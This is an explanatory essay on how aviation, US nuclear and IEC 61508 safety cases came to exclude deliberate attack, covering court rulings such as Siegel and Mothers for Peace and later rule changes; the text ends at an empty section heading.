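# Deliberate attack and the safety case: how malicious actors were left out, and what brought them back in

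## What a safety case is and how attack came to be left out

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The company that builds or runs the system usually writes it, and a regulator, a customer or an independent assessor examines it before the system goes into service. Reactor operators, railways, chemical plants and carmakers produce arguments of this kind, though not always under that name; aircraft regulators use the term "system safety assessment". For decades most of these arguments covered breakdowns, mistakes and accidents but not deliberate attacks, which engineers left to the military, the police or a separate security team.

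A safety case is meant to show that a system is acceptably safe, not that harm is impossible. It lists what could go wrong and gives grounds for thinking that each item is rare enough or mild enough to accept. It doesn't cover anything missing from that list, however likely. A scope exclusion is a statement, definition or assumption that puts a source of harm outside what the safety case has to cover. Deliberate attack was a standard exclusion for a long time.

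### The vocabulary, using a school boiler

A school might have a gas boiler in its basement. A controller reads the water temperature and switches the burner off at 80°C. A separate electronic cut-out shuts the gas valve if the water reaches 95°C. The firm that services the boiler can log in to both devices over the internet.

A hazard is a potential source of harm. This definition comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, and Peter Ladkin's *The Notion of Security Risk* uses it unchanged. In the boiler, the hazard is overheated water under pressure, and the potential harm is a burst vessel and a scalded caretaker.

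A fault is a defect in a part, such as a relay whose contacts have begun to pit. It can be present for years without any effect. The failure comes when the contacts weld together and the controller can no longer switch off the burner. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 guidance on assessing aircraft systems, defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended, whether it stops working or does the wrong thing. The FAA distinguishes errors from failures. An installer who types 180 instead of 80 has made an error, and the burner then stays on too long even though every part of the controller works.

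An attacker is a person, group or program that deliberately tries to make a system cause harm or fail to prevent it, and a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use. Suppose the service firm never changed the factory password on the two devices. *Schneider on Security*, a computer-security text, describes vulnerabilities as unintended aspects of a system's design, implementation or configuration, and the password fits that description. Nothing has worn out or broken, and both devices accept new settings from whoever logs in, as their designers intended. An engineer who considers how each part of the boiler could fail may never consider the password.

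### One sentence about sabotage

In aircraft certification, one sentence in an FAA definition excludes deliberate attack. Under the American and European rules for large aircraft, both numbered 25.1309, a manufacturer has to show that the worse the effect of a system failure would be, the less probable the failure is. The analyst examines what the FAA calls failure conditions, which are conditions that failures or errors cause or help to cause. The analysis takes account of the phase of flight, adverse operating conditions and external events. The FAA defines an external event as an occurrence that originates outside the aircraft itself, such as a gust, icing, lightning, a bird strike, or a fire in the cabin or the baggage. The definition ends: "The term does not cover sabotage or other similar intentional acts."

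So a battery fire in a suitcase is an external event if it starts by accident, but not if a passenger lit it to bring the aircraft down, even though the heat and smoke are identical. Under the FAA's wording, a cable cut by a saboteur counts as a failure because it no longer functions as intended, but the analyst leaves sabotage out when estimating how often the cable will fail. The exclusion removes deliberate attack as a cause but keeps its effects in the analysis, and the analyst may miss them if no accidental cause leads to them.

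The first version of the guidance, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982), did not contain the sentence about sabotage. It defined an event as an occurrence that causes a change of state, and noted that some countries' authorities used a more specific definition. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), through which European regulators then wrote common rules, later issued their own text, close to an American revision of 1988. The JAA's *System Design and Analysis* defines an event as having its origin outside the aircraft, and adds, "The term is not intended to cover sabotage." Neither regulator gives a reason alongside the definition.

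A separate European rule, CS 25.1319, requires manufacturers to protect aircraft systems and networks from intentional unauthorised electronic interactions that could make the aircraft less safe. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) added it through *ED Decision 2020/006/R* (2020). The FAA proposed an American counterpart in August 2024, in *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024). In July 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) still described it as a proposal in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026). Meanwhile, the FAA was setting security conditions for individual aircraft designs.

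### Why engineers found the split natural

Legal reasons played a part, notably in the licensing of American reactors, but engineers also had their own. Peter Bishop, chief scientist at the consultancy Adelard, gave two in a short message to a mailing list for safety engineers, *EC 61508 and cybersecurity* (Bishop, 2015). In a conventional safety analysis, he wrote, the things that can go wrong, such as equipment breakdowns and power failures, form a relatively static set, and their likelihood is relatively constant. In security, the set keeps growing as people find new forms of attack on the same system, and the likelihood is variable and hard to quantify.

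Take likelihood. A manufacturer with 10,000 boilers in service, 50 of whose controllers stuck on last year, can put the failure rate at one in 200 per boiler per year and expect next year to look much the same. Aviation's best-known safety target came out of accident records in a similar way, and the JAA text retraces the steps. Serious accidents from operational and airframe causes had run at about one per million flight hours. About a tenth of those came from problems with the aircraft's systems. New designs should do no worse, so the ceiling for all system failures together is one serious accident in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that would prevent safe flight and landing, a number they openly call arbitrary, and shared the allowance out equally:

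10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from that reasoning, and the first step assumes that the past is a fair guide to the future, which may not be true for attacks. The GAO wrote in 2026 that there had been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, the electronics that control and monitor an aircraft. If a type of relay had no failures over that much flying, that would be strong evidence of a very low failure rate. But the lack of reported successful attacks reflects what attackers have so far wanted and managed to do, and the GAO adds that growing interconnection gives them more opportunities.

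Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, explains how the chance of harm can jump while the machine stays the same. Suppose the boiler's software has a hidden flaw that can leave the burner on. The flaw does damage only as often as chance triggers it, even after someone discovers it and works out which internal state sets it off, as long as they have no way to produce that state. Once someone develops an exploit, a working way to produce that state, Ladkin judges the chance of harm to be enormously higher. It then depends on whether anyone with access has the motivation and skill to use the exploit. After they have installed it, the chance depends only on the will and ability to trigger it. The cost of an attack changes too, because the exploit's owner can sell it or give it away, however hard it was to develop.

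Ladkin concludes that "probability" is the wrong word for the later steps, because no engineering concept yields the probability that someone has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to wreck something. This is a stronger position than Bishop's, which was only that the likelihood is hard to quantify. Ladkin's example shows the practical problem. A residual-current device cuts off a building's electricity when current leaks where it should not, and a safety analysis allows for it to malfunction once a year. An intruder who comes in through the smart meter reprograms the device to malfunction, and does so again the day after someone resets or replaces it. The building then has a malfunction every day, although the risk was judged acceptable on the assumption of one a year.

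Bishop's other point, about the list of causes, affects how long a safety case stays valid. An engineer can list most of what might go wrong with the boiler on a page or two: relay, sensor, gas valve, power supply, limescale, a careless installer. That list will need few additions over the boiler's life. But a list of attacks can become incomplete overnight when a stranger publishes a new technique, and inspecting the boiler will not reveal that this has happened.

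Bishop was answering Ladkin, who had argued on the same list that safety and security are less different than people suppose. In both, Ladkin argued, something makes the system do what its owners do not want, and the system's properties determine the consequences in the same way whether the event was accidental or deliberate. He proposed keeping the safety engineer's diagram of causes and effects and marking some of the events in it as intended. Bishop agreed about the consequences, so their disagreement is narrower than it first looks, and much of a safety analysis can be reused. For example, a burner that will not switch off overheats the water whether a thief or a worn relay is responsible. However, the causes and the numbers attached to them do not carry over.

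### Murphy's computer and Satan's

Attackers also respond to defences, which failures do not, and Bishop's two points do not capture this difference. A relay wears at the same rate whatever the owner installs beside it, so a second safety device brings a real and fairly predictable gain against failure, whereas an attacker looks at the second device and plans around it.

*Programming Satan's Computer*, by the security researchers Anderson and Needham, is about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges by which computers identify users and authenticate transactions. People kept finding bugs in well-known protocols years after publication, even though a protocol may involve only two to five messages. Anderson and Needham attribute this to a hostile opponent who can alter messages at will. They describe the programmer's task as programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously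 wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". By contrast, Schneier writes in *Security Engineering*, a reliable program has to work despite random errors and mistakes, on "Murphy's computer".

The relay on Murphy's boiler welds shut on some ordinary day, quite possibly in the summer holidays, and the cut-out closes the gas valve. An attacker with the factory password waits for a cold January morning when the building is full. The attacker first disables the cut-out, which heats nothing by itself and may go unnoticed, then raises the temperature setting. Safety engineers count on the fact that two such events would almost never coincide by chance. Under the JAA text, manufacturers are to allow for further failures after the first unless the joint probability is extremely low, and the chemical industry bases a calculation on multiplying the failure rates of successive protections. The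 multiplication is sound when the failures are independent. They are no longer independent when one person can cause both with the same password, and a third device with that password would add almost no protection.

Safety engineers know that failures can be dependent. The JAA text requires attention to common causes that can disable several parts together, such as local fires, loss of power and human error. An attacker can also disable several parts together but, unlike a fire, can choose when to do it.

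### Hard to count, but not therefore out of scope

These differences explain why a safety engineer who works from failure rates would rather hand attack to somebody else. They are a weaker reason for leaving it out altogether, because the same aircraft guidance already has other methods for causes that nobody can quantify. The JAA accepts that it is not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors that remain after testing, so it refers manufacturers to a separate standard that controls how they develop the software. The FAA excludes emergency evacuation equipment from the probability analysis, since too many factors can lead to an evacuation, and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. The JAA also has designers assume that any single element will fail during a flight "regardless of its probability".

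Ladkin offers such a method for attack. It rates a vulnerability by the barriers that remain: whether anyone knows of it, whether an exploit exists, whether there is a way to get the exploit into the system, and whether the exploit is already there. The analyst combines that rating with the severity of the hazard and does not have to invent a probability. But a rating such as "an exploit exists but nobody can yet install it" does not convert into accidents per flight hour, so the analyst cannot add it to the failure figures and compare the total with a target like 10⁻⁹.

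### Ignored, assigned or assumed away

A safety case may have no argument about attack because its writers ignored the subject, assigned it to someone else, or assumed that something prevents attacks.

When engineers don't think about attack, as the boiler's engineer never thought about logins, nothing in the safety case shows the omission. The FAA acknowledged a case of this in *Special Conditions* (2026), which concerns a modified Boeing 757. It wrote that its existing regulations "did not anticipate" networked aircraft systems of this kind, and that neither the regulations nor the current guidance address the security vulnerabilities that come with them.

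If a safety case assigns responsibility for attack to someone else, a reader can follow that up. The boiler's safety case, for example, might state that the school's IT contractor is responsible for passwords. The FAA's 2024 guidance on system safety comes close to this by listing three industry documents on airworthiness security as related material, alongside its sentence on sabotage. Conversely, the notes to *CS-25 Amendment 25* limit EASA's security rule to breaches that affect the safety of the aircraft, and leave the protection of passengers' credit-card data to airlines and manufacturers.

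Assigning security to another organization works only if that organization does the work. In American aviation, the FAA's mission is safety and the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) is security. The GAO found that the FAA had defined who was responsible for its cybersecurity goals but the TSA had not. The TSA's 2018 roadmap does not identify the offices that are to carry it out. Dividing responsibility can also leave gaps. The European security rule covers only electronic interactions, so cutting a cable by hand falls outside both that rule and the definition of an event, and preventing it is left to physical security such as guards and locked doors.

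Assuming that attack is prevented is different again, because this is a claim about the world that can stop being true. The boiler's safety case may take for granted that the two devices sit on a private network. When the service firm connects that network to the internet, the argument fails, even though neither its text nor the boiler's moving parts have changed. In March 2025 the equipment maker Honeywell proposed a similar change to the 757, applying to install a digital system that would connect the aircraft's "previously isolated" electronics to airline networks, wireless devices, the internet and satellite links. In response, the FAA required Honeywell to protect the aircraft's systems from unauthorised outside access, identify and assess the threats to them, and give operators procedures for maintaining the protection after later modifications.

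The FAA's account does not make clear whether the 757's original engineers relied on isolation as a defence or never considered an attacker. The two look the same on paper unless the safety case includes the isolation as a claim, with evidence for it.

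## Nuclear reactor licensing in the United States

Early in 1966 the utility Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, a swampy, unpopulated site about 25 miles south of Miami. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then licensed civilian reactors, could not permit a plant that would harm "the common defense and security" or "the health and safety of the public". Paul Siegel, who lived in Miami, asked to take part in the hearing. He wanted the AEC to judge the reactors against a bombing attack from nearby Cuba, which had a communist government and, he said, an unstable leader. Siegel was concerned with the probability of an attack between 1970 and 2011, when he expected the reactors to be running, rather than in 1967.

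The hearing board admitted Siegel to the proceeding and asked the AEC whether it should consider enemy action. Six days later the AEC told it not to. The AEC had approved a draft rule on the subject on 9 February 1967, the day before the board heard argument about Siegel's request. When Siegel tried to raise attack in cross-examination, the board sustained objections. The board later found the reactors compatible with the nation's defence and the public's safety, and stated that it had not considered enemy action in reaching that conclusion.

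The rule took effect in October 1967 as section 50.13 of the federal nuclear regulations (10 CFR 50.13). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor licensing after Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, still publishes it. The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) does not require an applicant to provide design features or other measures specifically to protect against attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The AEC argued mostly about the weapons of hostile states, but the words "other person" extend the exclusion to a lone saboteur, provided that person counts as an enemy.

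### Three reasons, and a court that deferred

Siegel, acting as his own lawyer, challenged the permits and the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington and lost on both. The court's opinion in *Paul Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission*, by Judge McGowan (1968), records three reasons the AEC gave for its approach.

One of the AEC's reasons was that nobody could practicably anticipate an enemy's attack and design a civilian plant against it. This is hard to dispute for what the AEC called "the full range of the modern arsenal of weapons". No utility could have built a reactor to survive a nuclear warhead, and Siegel's forty-year horizon made prediction even harder. But the AEC reasoned from the worst attacks to all attacks. A plant that cannot withstand a warhead may still withstand a truck bomb or a few people with rifles. The AEC partly conceded this when it noted that the massive containment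 building and the rapid-shutdown systems, which were there for accidents, would also be useful in an attack. In 1977, within ten years of the rule, the NRC began to require security plans built around a specified group of attackers, which meant it considered some attacks foreseeable enough to plan for.

The AEC also argued that, by settled tradition, the military deals with enemies and the whole nation shares the risk. A similar argument about jurisdiction comes up again with public AI models. It is sensible for bombers from Cuba, since a power company cannot run its own air defences. It is less convincing for sabotage, because the company hires the staff, controls the gate and decides where the backup pumps go. The air force also does not choose where utilities put reactors, so if the licensing body will not ask whether a site or design makes an attack worse, the question may never come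 up. And although the nation may share the cost of defence, the people of Miami would have been exposed to more of the fallout than the rest of the country.

The last reason was secrecy. Much of the relevant information was classified, and the AEC thought it undesirable to discuss the rest publicly. These concerns justify closed hearings, but they are a weak reason to skip the analysis, because officials with clearance can read a classified threat assessment. The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot check the result. It also makes it harder for safety and security staff to write a single argument together.

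The court had to decide only whether the AEC had exceeded the unusually broad discretion Congress gave it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, not whether these reasons were good. McGowan found nothing in the Act that required the AEC to consider enemy action. He concluded that "common defense and security" referred to such things as keeping nuclear material available to the military and out of disloyal hands, and that "health and safety" referred to industrial accidents. An applicant therefore had to prove its plant secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against whatever weapons a foreign enemy might have in 1984. The AEC believed that requiring protection against enemy attack would stifle civilian nuclear power, and McGowan saw no conflict between that view and the purposes of the Act.

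Siegel's main evidence to the contrary was the insurance scheme for nuclear accidents that Congress had set up in 1957. The scheme excluded acts of war, but a congressional committee had expected it to cover sabotage that was not an act of war. This suggests that Congress had at least thought about sabotage at reactors. McGowan called this evidence "very slender support", because the scope of an insurance scheme does not settle what a licensing hearing must cover. The ruling established that the AEC was allowed to leave enemy attack out of licensing, but neither the board nor the court examined whether Turkey Point could survive such an attack.

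### What a reactor risk figure leaves out

When the AEC wrote its rule, it had no calculated risk figures from which to exclude attack. Engineers assumed that certain severe accidents would happen and designed for them. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, there was no method for calculating the risk of the common water-cooled reactors until 1975. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards drafted numerical safety goals, and in 1980 it proposed that large-scale melting of the fuel should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years.

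The committee thought it would be difficult to demonstrate a much lower melt frequency with very high confidence, because of complications such as sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures. It therefore proposed a separate limit on the chance of a large release once the fuel had melted. This second safeguard seems a reasonable way to allow for sabotage, whose frequency nobody can quantify.

The NRC excluded sabotage from the safety goals in its 1986 policy statement, saying there was "no basis on which to provide a measure of risk". A later NRC staff paper on updating the goals still describes them as applying to reactor accidents and not to sabotage.

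This affects how to read any reactor risk figure calculated on the same basis. Suppose an operator publishes a core-damage frequency of one in 100,000 per year. The figure covers accidental causes, and the frequency from all causes is

10⁻⁵ + *a*,

where *a* is the yearly frequency of core damage from deliberate attack. If *a* is one in a million, the published figure is too low by about a tenth. If *a* is one in 10,000, the true total is eleven times the published one. Nobody knows *a*, so the figure is a lower bound on the total, and only if the accident estimate is itself right. A comparison between two plants has the same weakness, because the plant with fewer expected accidents may be the easier one to attack. The omission can also distort spending. The safety goals influenced the guidelines that the NRC uses to decide whether a plant must be upgraded, and an upgrade that helped only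 against saboteurs would show no benefit in a calculation confined to accidents.

The quantity *a* has two factors, how often attackers try and how likely they are to succeed when they do. Engineers can learn something about the likelihood of success by examining the plant or staging mock attacks, but neither method shows how often real attackers will try. NRC researchers faced this problem when they tried to measure how much changes in design and operation would reduce core melts from accidents, sabotage and tampering. They had assessments of plants against a specified attacking force, but did not use them because they contained no information about how often attacks would occur.

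### Terrorism and environmental review

The argument that nobody can measure the risk of attack reached the courts under a different law, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. In a case about the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit (1989) ordered the NRC to consider design changes that would lessen the effects of severe accidents, but let it leave out sabotage. According to the law reporter ELR's summary of *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, the court held that the NRC had reasonably concluded that existing techniques gave no meaningful basis for measuring the risk of sabotage.

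Another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, took the opposite view in 2006. In December 2001 Pacific Gas and Electric had applied to store spent fuel in up to 140 steel-and-concrete casks at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group joined by the Sierra Club, wanted the environmental review to cover terrorist attack. The NRC refused on four grounds taken from one of its earlier decisions. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Thomas (2006), writing for the court, found all four unreasonable.

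The NRC argued that an attack was too far removed from the natural or expected consequences of granting a licence. Thomas asked instead whether attack was so "remote and highly speculative" that NEPA did not cover it, and held that the NRC could not simply declare that it was. The NRC was then conducting a "top to bottom" review of its security against terrorists, and had required plants to plan for attack since 1977. It is fair to call this inconsistent with dismissing attack as speculative, but the precautions don't prove that an attack was likely, since it is sensible to guard against even very improbable disasters.

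Thomas replied more fully to the claim that the risk was unquantifiable and that any analysis of it was therefore likely to be meaningless. An analyst does not need the probability of an attack to work out the likely methods and weapons, the facility's weak points, or how much radioactive material would escape. The NRC had accepted this in 1983, when it proposed that safety reports use expert judgment and assumed scenarios for earthquakes, sabotage and multiple human errors, because data on them were scarce. No law that the NRC cited allowed it to leave out an environmental consequence by labelling the risk unquantifiable.

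Most of this reply is sound, as the Diablo Canyon file illustrates. The California Energy Commission had asked how the NRC was deciding on cask spacing and the use of earth banks to make the casks less vulnerable. An engineer can compare two layouts under the same assumed attack without knowing how often attacks happen. The frequency matters later, in deciding whether the better layout is worth its price. Thomas's further claim that the NRC had not shown the risk to be unquantifiable is weaker. A footnote cites the national terrorism alert system as evidence that the risk could be quantified, but a nationwide alert level is almost no help in estimating the chance of an attack on one fuel store.

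The NRC was right that NEPA no longer required a "worst-case" analysis. Thomas answered that the group had asked for a study of the range of likely effects of an attack, not a worst-case analysis, and that a low probability does not by itself make an event a worst case.

On secrecy, Thomas relied on a 1981 Supreme Court decision about a Navy facility in Hawaii that could hold nuclear weapons. The Court had held that the Navy must consider environmental effects even where it could not publish the results. Thomas reasoned that secrecy might change the procedure without removing the duty to consider those effects. He added that secrecy did not explain why members of the public could not give information to the NRC, even if they received none in return.

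The victory was limited. The court rejected the group's claims under the Atomic Energy Act, so the ruling left *Siegel* in place and did not require any plant to withstand an attack. The court sent the environmental review back to the NRC without telling the agency what to conclude.

### The case for leaving terrorism out

Three years later the Third Circuit heard a similar claim about Oyster Creek, an ageing reactor on the New Jersey coast whose owner wanted to run it for another twenty years. The state's environmental agency asked for a study of an attack by aircraft. In *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Roth (2009) rejected the request and made a better case for the exclusion than the NRC had made in California.

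Roth started from two Supreme Court decisions. In 1983 the Court held that NEPA covers an effect only if it has a "reasonably close causal relationship" to a change in the physical environment. In 2004 it held that an agency need not study effects that it has no authority to prevent. A NEPA study is meant to inform a decision, which it cannot do if the agency is unable to act on the findings. Roth read the two cases as limiting NEPA roughly to effects within an agency's control. The NRC controls the equipment inside a plant, but Congress and the FAA control the airspace above it. For an aircraft to hit Oyster Creek, a criminal would have to act and every agency responsible for stopping such attacks would have to fail. Tort law supported the same conclusion, since Roth's court had earlier refused to hold fertiliser makers responsible for the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center.

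Roth also argued that studying air attack site by site would take up agencies' limited time with risks the NRC has little control over. She wrote that decisions about security spending are better made centrally and depend on information that a public process cannot use. The NRC's own security spending did not show that NEPA applied, because even the Ninth Circuit had held in another case that taking precautions against a risk does not create a duty to study it. Roth added that the 2006 ruling did not mention the Supreme Court's 2004 decision, and that no other appeals court had required a study of terrorism.

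The argument about control is strong when applied to the aircraft but weaker when applied to the building. The NRC cannot stop a hijacker, but it can refuse a licence or ask for thicker walls, and a study of what happens when an aircraft hits the building would inform both decisions.

Roth's second, independent ground was that the NRC had already done the analysis. Its general environmental study of 1996, which covered all American plants, had concluded that the risk from sabotage was small, although nobody could quantify it accurately, and that the damage would be no worse than in a severe accident. New Jersey had offered no evidence that an aircraft attack would be different and no better way to study it. That was enough to decide the case, since the burden was on the state, but it is less satisfying as an assessment of risk. If an attack can do no more damage than a severe accident, the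 consequences have an upper limit, but their frequency is still unknown. The NRC's conclusion that the risk is small therefore depends on its confidence in its security rules and its belief that sabotage is not reasonably to be expected.

Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) noted that the two appeals courts now disagreed. Outside the Ninth Circuit, the NRC continued to hold that NEPA does not require a study of terrorism.

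### An analysis that outsiders could not check

In California, meanwhile, the NRC had carried out the study it had called meaningless. Its staff picked "plausible" attacks with the help of police and intelligence agencies, including a ground assault and the impact of a large aircraft. Judge Thomas (2011), in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, reports the staff's finding that even in the most severe of these attacks, the nearest resident would probably receive a radiation dose well below 5 rem. For comparison, the AEC's siting rules used a whole-body dose of 25 rem. The staff could not readily quantify the probability of attack and judged it "qualitatively" acceptable. They finished the study little more than a year after the 2006 ruling.

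Mothers for Peace thought the NRC had chosen the wrong attacks to study. The group proposed a scenario in which an attacker sets fire to a canister, so that the fuel and its zirconium cladding burn and spread contamination widely. It also wanted to see the NRC's secret scenarios and argue about them in a closed hearing. Thomas, who had ruled for the group in 2006, ruled against it. He held that neither NEPA nor the Atomic Energy Act requires a closed hearing, and that the NRC could reasonably decide that the risk of disclosure outweighed the benefit, even if the group's lawyer and expert had security clearances. Staff had assured the NRC that they knew of the fire scenario and that it did not change their conclusion.

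Together, the two rulings required the NRC to do the analysis but allowed it to withhold the important parts. A dose below 5 rem is reassuring only if the staff chose the right attacks to analyze, and nobody outside the government could check that choice.

### Attackers written into the rules

American reactor regulation deals with deliberate attack mainly through a separate set of security rules, which have their own plans, inspectors and vocabulary. These rules centre on the design basis threat, which describes the number, training, weapons and tactics of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. The NRC revised it in 2007, after the attacks of September 2001. A plant has to detect these attackers, assess what they are doing, and stop them before they can cause a dangerous release. The rules have required at least ten armed responders.

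The design basis threat avoids the need to estimate how often attacks happen by assuming that one does, much as European aircraft designers must assume that any single element will fail. The result is a pass or a fail, which cannot be added to a core-damage frequency. The threat also defines how strong an attack the operator must, in practice, defend against. The plant depends on the government for protection against a stronger enemy, as the AEC intended in 1967. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether this limit is in the right place, because the details are secret.

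The NRC added two relevant rules in 2009. The cyber rule, 10 CFR 73.54, requires operators to protect the computers and networks that matter for safety, security and emergency response. The aircraft impact rule, 10 CFR 50.150, requires designers of new reactors to assess a crash by a large airliner. They must show that, with little help from operators, the core would stay cooled or the containment would stay intact, and they must meet a similar test for spent fuel. The AEC had thought it impracticable to design against attack, but this rule makes the task manageable by limiting it to one weapon. The rule also bears on Roth's argument about control, since it regulates the building and leaves control of the aircraft to others. It does not cover older plants such as Oyster Creek.

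### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and make its security rules less burdensome and "responsive to credible risks". In February 2026 the NRC abandoned three pending rules that would have strengthened security for spent fuel and for a future underground repository. Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026) reports that the NRC cited the order as one reason.

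The main security proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), followed in June 2026. It would replace the phrase "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" throughout the security rules, though the commissioners had already decided in 2016 that the two mean the same in practice. The proposal would also make a more substantial change to what a plant's guards must prevent. At present, a plant must prevent significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the proposal, it would have to prevent any release above the dose limits that the licensing rules already use for accidents.

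An operator that chose the new approach would look for "achievable target sets". These are combinations of equipment that the attackers in the design basis threat could destroy, causing a release above the limits before anyone could prevent it. If the operator could show that no such sets exist, without counting on guards, alarms or action by staff, the plant would be exempt from most of the main physical security rule, 10 CFR 73.55. The cyber rule would still apply where relevant. If the argument depended on staff or guards, the operator would have to make sure they would be there when needed.

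This would give designers a reason to consider attackers from the start, which 10 CFR 50.13 never did. A small reactor that stays within the dose limits whatever the specified attackers do to it has less need for an armed force. But the plant's security would then depend heavily on one analysis. If the analyst overlooked a way in, or the real attackers were stronger than the specified ones, fewer guards would be on site to respond.

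The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers drug testing and working hours, would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for the industry. Existing plants that comply with the present rule could keep their current arrangements. The chairman, Ho Nieh, argued in the NRC's announcement that the old rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) calls the proposal a way to save reactor owners money and warns that it would let them dramatically weaken their defences against terrorists.

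None of this had become binding by late October 2026. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a rule on the use of government test data as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalized under the order. Two days later, according to Newsroom America, the NRC finished a rule to speed up contested licensing hearings, the kind of proceeding in which both Siegel and Mothers for Peace raised the subject of attack. The rule is meant to resolve the simplest cases in about six months. The exclusion that Siegel fought, 10 CFR 50.13, has outlasted the AEC. In October 2025, the NRC's published text of it still carried its 1967 date, with no later amendment.

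## IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety

The NRC's rules cover one industry in one country. Engineers in many other industries use IEC 61508, a seven-part standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first issued in 1998. It covers functional safety, which the 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* defines as the part of overall safety that depends on the safety-related system functioning correctly. In the school boiler, the electronic cut-out is part of functional safety because it has to act when the water overheats, while a thicker boiler wall is not, because it protects people without having to act. The standard also excludes the risk of an electric shock from the cut-out itself.

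The IEC meant the standard partly as a template for industry-specific standards. Process plants, railways and carmakers all have adapted versions (the carmakers' is ISO 26262), and an engineer in an industry without one can apply IEC 61508 directly. A sentence about attack in the general standard can therefore influence many other standards. IEC 61508 also has some legal weight. Ladkin (2019), in *Duty of care and engineering functional-safety standards*, reports that Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has used conformance with it since the late 1990s as a guideline for enforcement when a system the standard covers harms someone.

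### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

Ladkin's chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* explains the method with a chemical reactor whose contents give off heat as they react, so the hazard is overheating. The engineer estimates how bad the result could be, normally taking the worst case, and how likely it is, then compares that risk with the acceptable level. If the risk is too high, the engineer redesigns the process or adds a safety function. In this example, the safety function reads the temperature, shuts off the inflow and opens a vent.

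Ladkin supposes that the vessel overheats no more than once a year. Suppose also that every unchecked overheating ends in a rupture, and that the operator can tolerate one rupture in 5,000 years. The safety function may then fail on at most

(1/5,000 per year) ÷ (1 per year) = 2 × 10⁻⁴

of the occasions when the plant needs it. The standard sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and this one falls in SIL 3.

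| SIL | Probability of dangerous failure when needed, for functions that rarely act | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions that act often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The lowest failure figure a developer may claim for a single system is the lower limit of SIL 4. The IEC does not decide which level a particular machine needs, but offers example methods for choosing one, none of them compulsory. It also accepts that developers generally cannot put a probability on design mistakes, including software errors, but it lets a developer who has met all the standard's requirements claim to have reached the target. A SIL therefore reflects both estimated failure rates and the care taken in development.

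These estimates do not hold if an intruder gets into the control system. Ladkin describes how an intruder could overheat the vessel, make it overheat far more often than the analysis assumed, or interfere with the safety function by blocking its temperature readings or changing its program. If the intruder disables the function completely, its probability of failure rises from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 at a time the intruder chooses.

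### The scope clauses of 1998 and 2010

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998) excludes from its scope "the precautions that may be necessary to prevent unauthorized persons damaging" functional safety or otherwise adversely affecting it. The exclusion is item j, the last in the scope clause, and no reason is given there.

The rules for hazard analysis in that edition did not clearly cover deliberate attacks. Engineers had to identify hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Misuse here means an unintended use that can result from common human behaviour, such as a worker propping open a safety gate. Ladkin doubts that the term covers hacking, because finding a vulnerability may take skilled people months or years, which is not common behaviour.

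The IEC's redline version of the second edition (2010) marks every change from the first. The old exclusion remains, relettered as item l, with the words "see k) above" added. Item k is new and "requires malevolent and unauthorised actions to be considered during hazard and risk analysis". A note under it refers to IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. Item m, also new, states that the standard does not specify requirements for security policies or the services needed to carry them out.

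Item k concerns the analysis and item l concerns the precautions, so the two do not contradict each other. The engineer responsible for the reactor vessel has to consider whether somebody might hold the inflow valve open on purpose, but IEC 61508 does not specify which lock, password or firewall would stop them. This is close to the reverse of the FAA's sentence on sabotage, which removes attack as a cause and keeps its effects in the analysis. The IEC restored attack as a cause and referred the reader elsewhere for the defence. This is an improvement on the 1998 text, provided that somebody does the security work.

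### What "shall" and "should" require

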